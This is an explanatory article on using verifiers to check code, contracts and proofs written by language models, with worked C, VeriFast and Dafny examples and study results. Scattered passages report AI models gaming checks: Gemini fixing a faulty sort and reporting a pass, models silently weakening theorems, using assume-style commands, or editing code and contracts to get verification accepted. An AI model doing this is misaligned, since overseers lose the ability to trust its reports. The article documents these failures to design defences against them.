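# Checking AI-generated code, annotations and labels: what a verifier can confirm and what it cannot

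## What a mechanical check is, and which AI outputs admit one

In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that code meets a specification for every input the specification covers. A specification is a formal statement of what the code must do or must never do. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write much of what verifiers are given, including the code, hints that help with the proof, and sometimes the specification. They also write summaries, diagnoses and labels, which no verifier can accept as input.

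Suppose a model proposes a loop invariant for a function written in the programming language C. A loop invariant is a statement that holds before a loop and after every pass through it. If the proposed invariant is wrong, the verifier fails to prove it and sends it back, which takes some computing time and another request to the model. Suppose the same model also labels a forum message ("say that again and you're dead") as harmful. If the message was a joke between friends, the wrong label takes effect and the joke is removed. If the model instead labels a real threat as harmless, the threat stays up. The system detects no error in either case. A moderator may later read the message and disagree with the label, but neither judgment is a proof.

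The model's skill has little to do with this. It might get 95% of labels right and only 30% of invariants, and the invariants that come back from the verifier would still be the safer thing to act on. An output is mechanically checkable when three conditions hold:

1. The claim is in a formal language, so that its meaning is fixed.
2. A procedure decides whether the evidence offered establishes the claim.
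3. The procedure does not rely on whoever made the suggestion.

The label "harmful" on a forum post fails the first condition. The model can give reasons for the label, but there is no procedure for deciding whether they prove it correct. A second model can grade the label, but that grade is another judgment, and the second model may make the same mistakes. People can estimate how often such labels are wrong from statistics on a sample. The conditions apply to claims rather than subjects, so a different label on a forum post, such as "this message links to a domain on the following list", can meet all three.

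### A ten-line program

The function below adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. The lines that begin with `//@` are for the verifier, and the compiler ignores them. The notation is a simplified version of what real C verifiers read.

```
int sum_to(int n)
//@ requires 0 <= n && n <= 1000;
//@ ensures result == n*(n+1)/2;
{
  int i = 0, s = 0;
  while (i < n)
  //@ invariant 0 <= i && i <= n && s == i*(i+1)/2;
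  { i = i + 1; s = s + i; }
  return s;
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines form the function's contract, the part of a specification that belongs to one function. The `requires` line is the precondition, which must hold on entry, and the `ensures` line is the postcondition, which the function guarantees on exit. The `invariant` line is a proof annotation, which helps the verifier find a proof without changing the contract. If it is missing, the verifier may be unable to prove that the function satisfies its contract.

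The verifier generates proof obligations from the code, contract and annotation. These are the logical statements it must establish before it accepts the code. For loops, it follows a rule from Hoare logic, a system for reasoning about programs that dates from 1969. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of invariants written by language models, presents the rule as three obligations. If P is what holds before the loop, B is the loop condition, S is the loop body, Q is the postcondition and I is the invariant, then P must imply I; one run of S from a state where I and B hold must end in a state where I holds; and I and "not B" together must imply Q.

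All three obligations hold here. On entry, i and s are both 0, and 0 equals 0·1/2. For the second obligation, assume the invariant and i < n, and run the body once. Then i becomes i+1, and s becomes i(i+1)/2 + (i+1), which equals (i+1)(i+2)/2, the same formula for the new i. Since the old i was below n, the new one is at most n. On exit, i < n is false and i ≤ n is true, so i equals n and s equals n(n+1)/2. The verifier passes each obligation to a solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true. The formula describes a violation of the obligation, so if no values make it true, the obligation holds.

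A verifier for C also has to rule out overflow. With n at most 1,000, the sum never exceeds 500,500, which fits in a 32-bit integer. At n = 100,000 it would be 5,000,050,000, which doesn't fit, so the verifier would reject the function without the upper bound in the precondition. With the bound, every call to the function needs a proof that the number passed is in range.

The loop rule covers only runs that end, so showing that the function returns requires a separate proof of termination. With an empty loop body, all three obligations would still hold, because i and s would never change, but the function would run forever for any n above 0.

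If a person writes the contract to be proved and a model writes only supporting specifications, such as invariants, the model cannot cause a false acceptance. *Next Steps in LLM-Supported Java Verification* (Teuber and Beckert, 2025) illustrates this with KeY, a Java verifier, and two small functions. The function f returns g(−x), and its contract promises −2x. The function g returns x + x and has no contract. KeY verifies each function separately and relies only on g's contract when verifying f, so it cannot prove f until someone supplies a contract for g. If a model offers "g returns 2x", KeY proves that from g's code and uses it to prove f. If the model offers "g returns 3x", the proof of g fails. If it offers "g returns an even number", which is true but too weak to be useful, the proof of f fails. If the model also writes f's contract, KeY can guarantee only what Teuber and Beckert call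 internal consistency, meaning that the code matches the specification, which almost any code does when the specification is weak.

The verifier must prove a suggested invariant before using it. Wei and colleagues send two queries for each candidate. The first checks whether the candidate holds on every run, and the second checks whether the target property follows when the candidate is assumed. Without the first query, the second would be worthless, because a model could output "0 = 1", which is false on every run, and every property would follow from it.

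### Proved, refuted, no verdict

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts every true one. Wei and colleagues require their verifier to be sound but not complete, so it can answer "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive".

The ten-line program can produce each of them. The verifier proves it as written. Changing `i < n` to `i <= n` makes the loop run once too often, and n = 0 is then a counterexample, since anyone who runs that input will see the function return 1 where the contract requires 0. Restoring the program and reducing the invariant to `0 <= i && i <= n` produces the third outcome. The program is still correct and the invariant still holds on every pass, but it now leaves s unconstrained, so the last obligation fails. The solver may print values that violate the obligation, such as i = 3, n = 3, s = 99, but they don't show a bug in the program,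 because no run ever reaches them.

An output marked "not verified" may still be correct. Wei and colleagues give an example with a program that must never let x equal 700. The invariant x > 0 is correct but doesn't help the verifier prove this, because it doesn't rule out 700. The invariant "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" does, since 700 leaves remainder 0. An inconclusive answer can also come from a time limit or a weakness of the tool.

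On 866 C programs from a verification competition, Wei and colleagues' verifier confirmed 342 invariants from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 710 from GPT-5.2, the best of the nine models they tried. GPT-5.2's other 156 invariants may still be true. Few of the 710 confirmed invariants led to new proofs. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, GPT-5.2's invariants let the verifier prove 21 programs that it could not prove alone, but with 500 seconds they added only one, so they mostly saved time.

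A test is also a mechanical check, but of a much smaller claim. For example, "`sum_to(10)` returns 55" is a formal claim, and running the function decides it. One failing test refutes the contract, while a passing test proves it only for the input tested. The contract above allows only 1,001 inputs, so running them all would prove it. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to run at a billion per second. Testers sample inputs instead, so a version of `sum_to` that returns 0 when n is 617 but is otherwise correct passes every test suite that leaves out 617.

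A verifier covers all inputs at once by reasoning about the code, but Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that such reasoning has a limit. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. A sound verifier that always stops must therefore stop without an answer on some programs.

A loop may run any number of times, but an invariant lets the verifier check a single pass instead of all of them. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) notes that finding invariants is undecidable in general. The models in that study reached verified invariants in at most 49% of cases, and only with careful instructions. Once the invariant is in place, none of the obligations contains a loop, which makes them easier to check, though not always easy. The invariant in the example multiplies i by i + 1, and no algorithm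 can decide every formula with products of whole-number variables, although solvers can handle small ones like this.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes the resulting division of labour as "guess" and "check", where the model guesses and existing tools check. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the C verifier of that name, describes a version in which the verifier uses the valid guesses in its own proof and returns the invalid ones to the model for another attempt.

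### Fifty years of not trusting the prover

Researchers separated finding a proof from checking it long before language models existed. Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath of 1967 was a formal language for mathematics with a program that checked proofs written in it. It began the line of proof assistants, systems in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recounts that storing those steps was a problem for Robin Milner's Stanford LCF of 1972, because the proofs filled the memory of a machine that could address little more than one megabyte.

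Milner's Edinburgh LCF, which Paulson (2025) dates to 1975 in *50 years of proof assistants*, performed the steps of a proof but kept only the theorem. Its programming language had a special type for theorems, and only the axioms and rules of inference could produce a value of that type. Users could therefore write any program to search for proofs, and a bug in it might prevent it from finding a theorem but could not cause it to produce a false one.

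The drawback is that a sceptic has to trust the core, because no proof is kept to check again. The alternative, which Paulson calls the de Bruijn criterion, is to store the complete low-level proof so that a small independent program can check it, as the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) does. Keeping the trusted code small matters in both designs. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* explains that provers grow large and ugly because someone can always add features that prove a few more theorems, while a bug in the checker is a security hole for everything that relies on it.

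*Proof-Carrying Code* (George Necula, 1997) applied the idea to programs from strangers. The recipient publishes a safety policy. The sender compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the proof with the code, including an invariant for every loop. The recipient then computes from the received code the exact statement that must be proved, and checks that the proof establishes it. This stops a sender from enclosing a valid proof about some other program. Tampering with the code or proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy. Necula considers a digital signature weaker because it only identifies the sender, and trusted people make mistakes.

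The recipient still has to trust the checking program and the policy, and the policy may not require much. Necula's worked example is a routine that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires the routine to read only from permitted memory and to return an integer, so a routine that always returned 0 would satisfy it.

Besides mathematical proofs, programs can supply other evidence for their answers. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, survey programs that return a certificate with each answer, which a simple checker can use to confirm it. For example, a program might decide whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. If it returns only "yes" or "no", the user has to trust it. A certifying program returns the colouring with a "yes", and the checker looks at each link. With a "no",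 it returns a closed loop made of an odd number of links, around which two colours cannot alternate. The user needs to understand why such a loop rules out a colouring, but not why every network without a colouring contains one. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. If the checker rejects a certificate, the answer may still be correct, as with a rejected proof.

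### What a checker's errors do to the accepted answers

Suppose a proposer is right with probability p. A checker accepts right answers at rate c and wrong ones at rate a. Out of all proposals, a share pc is right and accepted, and a share (1−p)a is wrong and accepted, so the wrong share of accepted answers is

(1−p)a / (pc + (1−p)a).

If a checker accepts every right answer (c = 1) and one wrong answer in a hundred (a = 0.01), the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on how often the proposer is right. That share is 2.3% when the proposer is right 30% of the time, but about 50% when the proposer is right 1% of the time, because the checker then receives far more wrong answers for each right one. In the 1% case, lowering a to 0.001 still leaves about 9% of accepted answers wrong. Rejecting right answers also increases the share. In the 30% case, with a = 0.01, a checker that rejects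 half of them (c = 0.5) raises it from 2.3% to 4.5%.

Trying again does not help with this. Iyengar (2026) shows in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that if a user makes N independent tries and picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance of getting a right answer is the share of accepted answers that are right times the chance that the checker accepts at least one. For the 1% proposer, 100 tries give a right answer 44% of the time, a wrong one 43% of the time, and no accepted answer 13% of the time. More tries reduce that 13%, adding about equally to the chances of a right and a wrong answer. On an impossible task, where every answer is wrong, the checker accepts at least one of 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

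If a = 0, no accepted answer is wrong, however poor the proposer, and on an impossible task the checker never accepts anything. The value of c then affects only the number of tries needed. A sound checker that rejects half the right answers doubles the expected number. Teuber and Beckert could therefore draw up to 50 attempts per task from GPT-4o, an older model, without worrying that KeY would accept a wrong one. In one set of runs, this approach filled in 23 of 27 missing invariants and 7 of 14 missing function contracts.

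The 63% figure assumes that the tries are independent, but real tries are not. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Checkers also tend to make the same mistakes. About a third of the wrong answers on a related benchmark fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If a checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, submitting a wrong answer 100 times is no more likely to succeed than submitting it once. A proposer that searches for the checker's weaknesses may need far fewer than 100 tries to get a wrong answer accepted.

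The value of a is not a fixed property of the checker either. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programming tasks that come with a few tests, let models retry until those tests passed, and ran the passing programs through a much larger hidden set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first tests but failed the larger set. When Stroebl and colleagues added a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of tries was often below ten, even if computing was free. Hard tasks need many tries because p is low, and the formula shows that a low p also raises the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues class unit tests as imperfect checkers and proof checkers as the exception, with a equal to zero.

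### Kleppmann's argument

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. Kleppmann identifies the effort of writing proofs as the obstacle. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Language models can now write such proofs, and Kleppmann thinks few jobs suit them better. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small and itself verified, so Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to slip a bad proof past it.

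The argument about effort has held up well. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about four days, whereas a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. The argument about safety rests on assumptions, each of which keeps a at zero. One is that the checker is sound, and this can fail. The release notes of Lean (2026), a widely used proof assistant, describe a bug in its core, fixed that July, that let a malicious program get any statement accepted.

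The proof must also add no assumptions of its own. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by proof engineers on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ACL2, a proof assistant with a command that makes it accept a statement without proof. The essay uses this command to get ACL2 to accept that 1 + 1 = 3. A careful colleague would flag such a line for review, but a model under pressure to produce a finished proof may use any method that gets the proof accepted.

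The proof also has to be about the program that will actually run. Many proofs are about a copy of the program, rewritten in the proof assistant's own language, and a model may correct errors in the copy. In an example from the essay, an early version of Google's Gemini was asked to write tests for a deliberately faulty sorting routine. It corrected the routine, tested the corrected version, and reported a pass. A proof about a corrected copy would likewise fail to show that the original program works, and the checker could not detect the change.

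Last, the statement must be the one that people care about. Kleppmann acknowledges this and expects the hard work to move to specifications, on the view that they are far quicker to write than proofs. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) likewise proposes that the verifier check the answer and the human check the question. I expect the assumption that the statement is the right one to fail most often in practice, because the party writing the statement is often the one that benefits from making it easier. According to the report on the compiler proof, models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. As a precaution, one commenter on the LessWrong essay writes the top-level theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are at least the commenter's own.

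## VeriFast annotations written by language models

The function `sum_to` needed one line of proof annotation. Programs that build linked structures in memory need many more, and writing them is slow expert work that people would like models to do. VeriFast is a verifier for such programs that handles parts of C, Java and Rust. Bart Jacobs, Jan Smans and Frank Piessens have developed it at KU Leuven in Belgium since 2008. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had three language models annotate 303 C functions, and VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results. This acceptance rate measures how useful the models were, but whether anyone can rely on an accepted function depends on which lines the model was free to change.

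### Permission to touch memory

VeriFast runs each function with symbols in place of actual values. According to *Verifying purely unsafe Rust programs with VeriFast* (Jacobs, 2025), the state of such a run consists of the symbol each variable holds, a list of assumptions about the symbols, and a symbolic heap, which lists the pieces of memory the function may use. At an `if`, VeriFast follows both branches, adding the condition to the assumptions in one and its opposite in the other. It abandons a branch whose assumptions contradict each other, since no real run can take it. Like the verifiers described earlier, it uses contracts at calls and invariants at loops, so a few symbolic runs cover every real one.

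The notation for the heap comes from separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2001 for programs that modify memory through pointers. Its basic statement is the points-to assertion, such as `p->val |-> 5`. This means that the field `val` of node `p` contains 5 and that the function owns the field, which gives it permission to read or write it. VeriFast reports an error if a function uses a field it doesn't own. When the function frees a node, VeriFast deletes the permissions for that node, so any later use of it fails verification. If the function ends with permissions that its postcondition doesn't return to the caller, VeriFast reports a memory leak.

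The separating conjunction, written `&*&`, joins statements about pieces of memory that do not overlap. For example, `x->next |-> a &*& y->next |-> b` implies that `x` and `y` are different nodes. With an ordinary "and", they could be the same node, and the verifier would have to check after every write through `x` whether its facts about `y` still held.

A points-to assertion covers one field, but a list can have any number of nodes. To describe a whole list, an annotator defines a recursive predicate, a named assertion that refers to itself:

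```
predicate lseg(node a, node b) =
  a == b ? true :
  a != 0 &*& a->val |-> ?v &*& a->next |-> ?n
  &*& malloc_block_node(a) &*& lseg(n, b);

predicate llist(node a) = lseg(a, 0);
```

`lseg(a, b)` stands for the nodes from `a` up to but not including `b`. If `a` and `b` are equal, the segment is empty. Otherwise the function owns both fields of `a`, has permission to free it (`malloc_block_node`), and owns the segment that starts at the next node. The question mark gives a name to the value found in a field. `llist(a)` is a segment that ends at the null pointer (0). It cannot contain a cycle, because `&*&` requires the nodes to occupy separate memory, so no node can appear twice.

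VeriFast normally needs the command `open` to replace a predicate with its definition, and `close` to turn the definition back into the predicate. Neither command can join two list segments of unknown length, because the number of steps would depend on the length. Joining them takes a lemma, a function that exists only in the annotations and whose body is its proof. `lseg_merge(x, y, z)` turns the segments from `x` to `y` and from `y` to `z` into one segment from `x` to `z`, calling itself once per node. VeriFast checks that every lemma terminates, because a lemma that called itself forever could otherwise "prove" anything. It does not check that ordinary functions terminate.

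### One missing line in append_tail

Fan and colleagues illustrate the work involved with `append_tail`, a function that adds a node to the end of a list. It has 16 lines of program code and 34 lines of what they call auxiliary specification. The contract is short. It requires `llist(head)` on entry and guarantees `llist(result)` on exit. The function creates the new node, then walks along the list to the last node and attaches the new one there. This is the walk, with some names changed:

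```
while (cur->next != 0)
/*@ invariant cur != 0 &*& lseg(head, cur)
      &*& cur->val |-> ?v &*& cur->next |-> ?nx
      &*& malloc_block_node(cur) &*& lseg(nx, 0); @*/
{
  node old = cur;
  cur = cur->next;
  //@ close lseg(nx, nx);
  //@ close lseg(old, nx);
  //@ lseg_merge(head, old, nx);
  //@ open lseg(nx, 0);
}
```

The invariant divides the list into the nodes already passed, the current node and the rest. Once `cur` has moved forward, the node it left has to join the passed part, and the new current node has to come out of the rest. The four annotations in the loop body do this:

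| Annotation | VeriFast removes | VeriFast adds |
|---|---|---|
| `close lseg(nx, nx)` | nothing | an empty segment |
| `close lseg(old, nx)` | the permissions for node `old` and the empty segment | `lseg(old, nx)` |
| `lseg_merge(head, old, nx)` | `lseg(head, old)`, `lseg(old, nx)`, `lseg(nx, 0)` | `lseg(head, nx)`, `lseg(nx, 0)` |
| `open lseg(nx, 0)` | `lseg(nx, 0)` | the permissions for node `nx` and the segment after it |

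If a model leaves out `close lseg(old, nx)`, VeriFast stops at the lemma call with the error "No matching heap chunks", followed by the predicate it was looking for. The program is still correct, and the heap contains every permission that makes up the segment, but those permissions haven't been folded into the `lseg` chunk that the lemma requires.

If the model writes the `close` but omits the lemma call, VeriFast reports the same error for a different predicate at the end of the loop body. The invariant there requires `lseg(head, nx)`, but the heap contains `lseg(head, old)` and `lseg(old, nx)` instead. Fan and colleagues found this omission in a model's output for a similar loop.

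A lemma can also be wrong. Jacobs's tutorial includes a first attempt at a lemma that adds a single node to the end of a segment. VeriFast rejects it because its precondition allows the new end to be the node where the segment began. The corrected lemma rules this out by also requiring the rest of the list, down to the null pointer. `lseg_merge` requires the segment from `z` to 0 for the same reason. The first attempt looks plausible enough that a reviewer could easily have approved it.

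### What the model must not change

Opening and closing predicates and calling lemmas only rearrange permissions that VeriFast has already established, so a mistake in these steps or in an invariant can only make verification fail. But if the language model changes the code or the contract, VeriFast may succeed in proving something other than what was intended.

A model could get `append_tail` to verify without any correct loop annotations by adding `head == 0` to its precondition. The list is then always empty, so VeriFast never reaches the loop and proves only that the function can append to an empty list. A model could also replace the whole body with `return head;`. This satisfies even the original contract, which requires the result to be a list but doesn't require it to contain the new value.

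Comparing the `requires` and `ensures` lines with the originals would not catch every such change. Fan and colleagues count predicates as auxiliary specification, but the meaning of `append_tail`'s contract depends on how `llist` is defined. If a model redefined `llist(a)` as `false`, the contract would look the same as before. When VeriFast opened the predicate, it would assume `false`, abandon the path and report no errors, whatever the rest of the function did. No caller could satisfy that precondition, so the problem would appear only when someone verified a caller. The definitions of all predicates that a contract uses are therefore part of the contract.

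Two commands are exceptions to the rule that a proof annotation can do no harm. One is `assume`, which adds a statement to the assumptions without proof. Jacobs's tutorial contains a lemma, marked as false in a comment, whose body is `assume(false)`. VeriFast accepts both the lemma and a program that uses it to reach a statement that must never execute. According to VeriFast's reference manual, a result obtained with the option `-allow_assume` holds only if the program violates none of these assumptions. The other exception is `leak`, which stops VeriFast from reporting an error about a piece of memory that will never be freed. A function with a `leak` command can pass verification and still leak memory on every call. A script can find both commands with a text search and reject them or show them to a person.

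VeriFast itself may also be wrong. Its developers have not verified it, and they write in the manual that unknown bugs "are almost certainly present". *Foundational VeriFast* (Jacobs, 2026) describes a version for Rust that reduces this risk. After accepting a program, it generates a proof for the proof assistant Rocq to check, so nobody has to trust the tool's 30,000 lines of code for that result.

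### 2,727 attempts

Fan and colleagues started from 60 C programs with complete annotations that VeriFast accepts. Fifty came from VeriFast's public repository, and the researchers wrote the other ten themselves so that no model could have seen them in training. They prepared three versions of each of the programs' 303 functions, all without proof annotations. The first describes the intended behaviour in English comments, and the second states it in a formal contract. The third adds to that contract the details VeriFast needs, such as limits on integers and permission to free each node.

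A pilot study compared eight ways of prompting, and the results favoured giving the model one function at a time, together with passages from the VeriFast tutorial and example programs that share keywords with that function. A second pilot narrowed ten models to three. Each of the three made one attempt at every version of every function, and VeriFast accepted 855 of the 2,727 outputs.

| Input | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Average |
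|---|---|---|---|---|
| English comments | 26.1% | 36.0% | 11.9% | 24.6% |
| Formal contract | 24.1% | 38.9% | 25.4% | 29.5% |
| Formal contract with details | 39.3% | 44.2% | 36.3% | 39.9% |

The type of program mattered more than the type of input. The models succeeded on 51.2% of functions with simple heap use, 30.9% of those that need recursive predicates, 12.3% of those with concurrency, and 11.4% of those with loops. GPT-4o succeeded on only 3.4% of the functions with loops.

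Most of the programs had been public for years, so the models may have seen the solutions. This doesn't seem to have helped them much. Given the most detailed contracts, each of the three models succeeded on 60% of the ten new programs, well above its rate on the whole set. But the new programs also needed less annotation, an average of 32 lines against 91, so they may have been easier.

The researchers repaired 354 rejected outputs by hand to find out why they failed, all from 50 functions on which the models had done badly. They counted 1,652 errors, between four and five per output. Only 102 of these, or 6%, were logical errors, such as an invariant stating that an array has ten elements where the proof needs ten zeros. Another 23% were syntax or type errors, such as a contract placed above the function's header instead of below it. In the remaining 71%, the annotations were true but insufficient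 for VeriFast to complete the proof, as with the missing `close` above. VeriFast can insert some `open` and `close` commands itself, and Fan and colleagues found that this would have fixed 39.4% of the errors involving those commands.

All 1,652 errors come from outputs that VeriFast rejected. Model fees for the full study were $636, or about 23 cents per attempt, so retrying would have been cheap. However, Fan and colleagues took only one answer per function and did not return VeriFast's error messages to the model. The 31.4% therefore measures first attempts by three models from 2024 and 2025, which are now old.

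This result was already a large improvement. *Evaluating the Ability of GPT-4o to Generate Verifiable Specifications in VeriFast* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by much of the same team, reported that VeriFast accepted 9 of 126 outputs. It counted whole files, so one bad function made a file fail, and its prompts contained no retrieved examples. Giving GPT-4o step-by-step instructions made no real difference, with 555 errors compared with 539 for a prompt of a few sentences.

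### Whether VeriFast proved the intended contract

The 2026 study let the models edit everything, so at least two researchers compared each output with its input. They found changed code in 246 outputs, or 9.0%. In 143 of these, the edit stopped the code from compiling, for instance by including a header file that doesn't exist. Most of the others changed the code's behaviour slightly, for instance by adding or deleting an `if`. The researchers judged 2,375 contracts (87%) equivalent to the original, 146 (5%) strengthened, 116 (4%) weakened and 90 (3%) altered in some other way. In the 2024 study, nine of the ten weakened contracts had lost a property, such as the value of an account's balance.

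Fan and colleagues count the strengthened contracts as preserving the intended behaviour. This is fair for postconditions, since a stronger one guarantees more. But with a stronger precondition, such as `head == 0` in the example above, the contract covers fewer calls.

The paper does not report how many of the 855 accepted outputs kept their code and contract, but its totals allow a rough lower bound. There were 206 weakened or otherwise altered contracts, and 103 code changes that did not break compilation. If each of these changes were in a different accepted output, 546 would remain, or 20% of all attempts. Counting strengthened contracts as changes too would lower this to 400, or 15%. The true figure is between 15% and 31.4%, the share of attempts accepted. It is probably well above the minimum, because most of the 90 "other" cases had missing or duplicated specifications, which VeriFast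 is likely to reject.

All but two of the 116 weakened contracts came from the versions with English comments. In those versions the model writes the contract itself, so there is no formal original to compare it with, and the researchers had to judge whether a formula meant the same as an English sentence. They initially disagreed more than 275 times on these outputs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.38 for contracts overall and 0.73 for changes to the code. They settled the disagreements by discussion. VeriFast's result for each proof is exact, but the 87% figure for equivalent contracts is based on human labels that no tool can confirm.

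If the input contains a formal contract, a script can do most of the checking. It removes the annotations from the model's output and checks that the remaining code is identical to the original. It then compares the contracts and the predicates they use with those in the input, and rejects the output if anything differs. If the output passes these checks and VeriFast accepts it, VeriFast has verified the original code against the original contract.

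Fan and colleagues consider this approach sound but too restrictive, because some programs cannot be verified without changing the contract or the code. In a simple case from the 2024 study, a function adds one to a counter, and its contract specifies that the value goes from v to v + 1. If v is the largest integer that fits, the addition overflows. VeriFast correctly rejects the function, and no proof annotation will help. Someone has to add a condition to the contract that v is below the maximum.

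The objection is correct about programs like this one, but that doesn't mean the model should make the change unsupervised. A script could stop at each difference between the original contract and the model's version and show it to a person. The researchers judged that 92 (5%) of the 1,818 outputs that started from a formal contract had changed its meaning in any direction, so the person would have few such changes to review, though a plain text comparison would also flag harmless rewording.

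VeriFast could check some of these contract changes. If the predicates are unchanged, someone can write a small function that has the original contract and only calls the changed function. VeriFast accepts it if the new contract requires no more and guarantees no less than the old one. For the counter, it would report an error at the call, because the original precondition does not guarantee that v is below the maximum. A person would then have to decide whether that limit is acceptable.

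### The same task for Frama-C

Frama-C is an open-source platform for analysing C programs, with an annotation language called ACSL. It does not use VeriFast's permissions. Its WP plug-in generates proof obligations and passes them to solvers (*AutoACSL*, 2026), much as in the `sum_to` example. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and OLMo 3.1 annotate 355 unannotated C programs in a single attempt. On average, solvers proved about 94% of the proof obligations for DeepSeek's annotations, 82% for GPT-5.2's and 83% for OLMo's.

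These rates can't be compared with the much lower 31.4%, because a file with nine of its ten obligations proved counts as 90% here, whereas VeriFast would reject the function. The averages also come from fewer than 180 runs per solver for each model, although the set has 355 programs. Most importantly, the models wrote the contracts as well as the proof annotations. Beg and colleagues report that some of these annotations were trivially true, so the solvers could prove them without establishing anything about the program. GPT-5.2 may have scored below DeepSeek because it attempted harder contracts or because it made more mistakes, and we can't tell which from the proof rate.

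Beg and colleagues also tested two tools that don't use a language model, and concluded that these are more reliable. One is a Frama-C plug-in that adds checks for run-time errors such as division by zero. The other is a script that writes annotations from patterns in the code. One scored about 99% and the other about 72%, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which was which. A tool can score highly by restating the code as a contract. For example, when the script finds an `if` that returns one expression in each branch, it writes a postcondition that requires the function to return the first expression if the condition holds and the second if not. If the programmer got the condition the wrong way round, the contract has the same mistake and the proof still succeeds.

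### Agents that read the error messages

Newer systems let a model try again after each rejection. *VeruSAGE*, a study of agents that annotate systems software for the Rust verifier Verus, reports that the best combination of model and agent completed over 80% of the tasks. Like VeriFast, Verus relies on annotations, but it is not based on separation logic.

The strongest result in separation logic comes from work in the proof assistant Rocq. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proof of every lemma in the four core modules of Iris, a large Rocq library that extends separation logic to concurrent programs. They then had the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, write new proofs without internet access. After each failure, the agent received the line where the proof broke, the error message and the statement still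 to prove, and it could retry up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79% at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. It also proved all 217 lemmas from a verification of Rust's standard libraries, including those for locks and shared pointers.

The original proofs are public, so the model may have learned from them, although Kan and colleagues found that its proofs differed from the originals in all but trivial cases. They also gave the agent 72 lemmas from parts of Iris that nobody had yet translated into Lean, and it proved those too.

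The Iris results do not carry over directly to VeriFast. An Iris lemma comes with its statement and supporting definitions, while a model that annotates C for VeriFast often has to invent the lemmas as well. VeriFast's error messages are also less helpful. Fan and colleagues note that messages about missing permissions often fail to point to the real cause, and they suggest giving the model the contents of the symbolic heap. Still, concurrency was among the hardest categories for the models in their study, and Iris is largely used to reason about concurrency. A 2026 agent given VeriFast's error messages would very likely score far above 31.4%.

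An agent with 30 attempts and permission to edit the file also has more opportunities to change the task. Kan and colleagues observe that it can delete or weaken a lemma and still leave a file that Rocq accepts. Their software therefore blocks any edit that adds an axiom, a new import or the command that skips a proof. After every turn, it also checks that the original lemma is still there and unaltered. Fan and colleagues found this comparison too restrictive for C programs. It had no drawback in Iris, because experts had already written the statements and proved each of them once. Kan and colleagues propose to have agents write the specifications next, and those will have no original to be compared with.

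## Dafny programs whose specification the model also wrote

Two thirds of the outputs in the VeriFast study started from a formal contract, so a script could check whether the model had changed it. When a user asks for a program in plain English and a model writes the specification, the code and the proof, a script has no original contract to compare against. Much of the research on this situation uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

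A Dafny method has `requires` and `ensures` lines, and its loops have invariants, much like the annotated C function `sum_to`. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same function as its example. That version needs no upper limit on n, because Dafny's `int` type holds whole numbers of any size. After verifying a program, Dafny can translate it into Python, Java or C++. A user can then run the result knowing that Dafny proved something about the program, without having read the Dafny text that states what it proved.

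When one model writes both the contract and the code, Dafny can confirm only that the two agree. If the model misread the request, it may well make the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed. The contract may also be so weak that verification is vacuous, meaning that the proof establishes nothing useful about the code.

### Three contracts for one request

Suppose the request is "return the maximum of `nums`", where `nums` is a list of whole numbers. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use this task to show two ways in which a verified program can be wrong. The first looks roughly like this:

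```
predicate IsMax(nums: seq<int>, r: int)
{
  r in nums && forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= r
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The predicate `IsMax` correctly defines r as the maximum if r occurs in the list and no element is larger (`|nums|` is the length of the list). But the method has no `ensures` line connecting it to the predicate, so Dafny accepts it even though it returns 0 for every list. Dafny checks only that the method terminates and causes no run-time error, such as reading past the end of the list. A script can catch this failure without proving anything, by looking for an `ensures` line that mentions `IsMax`.

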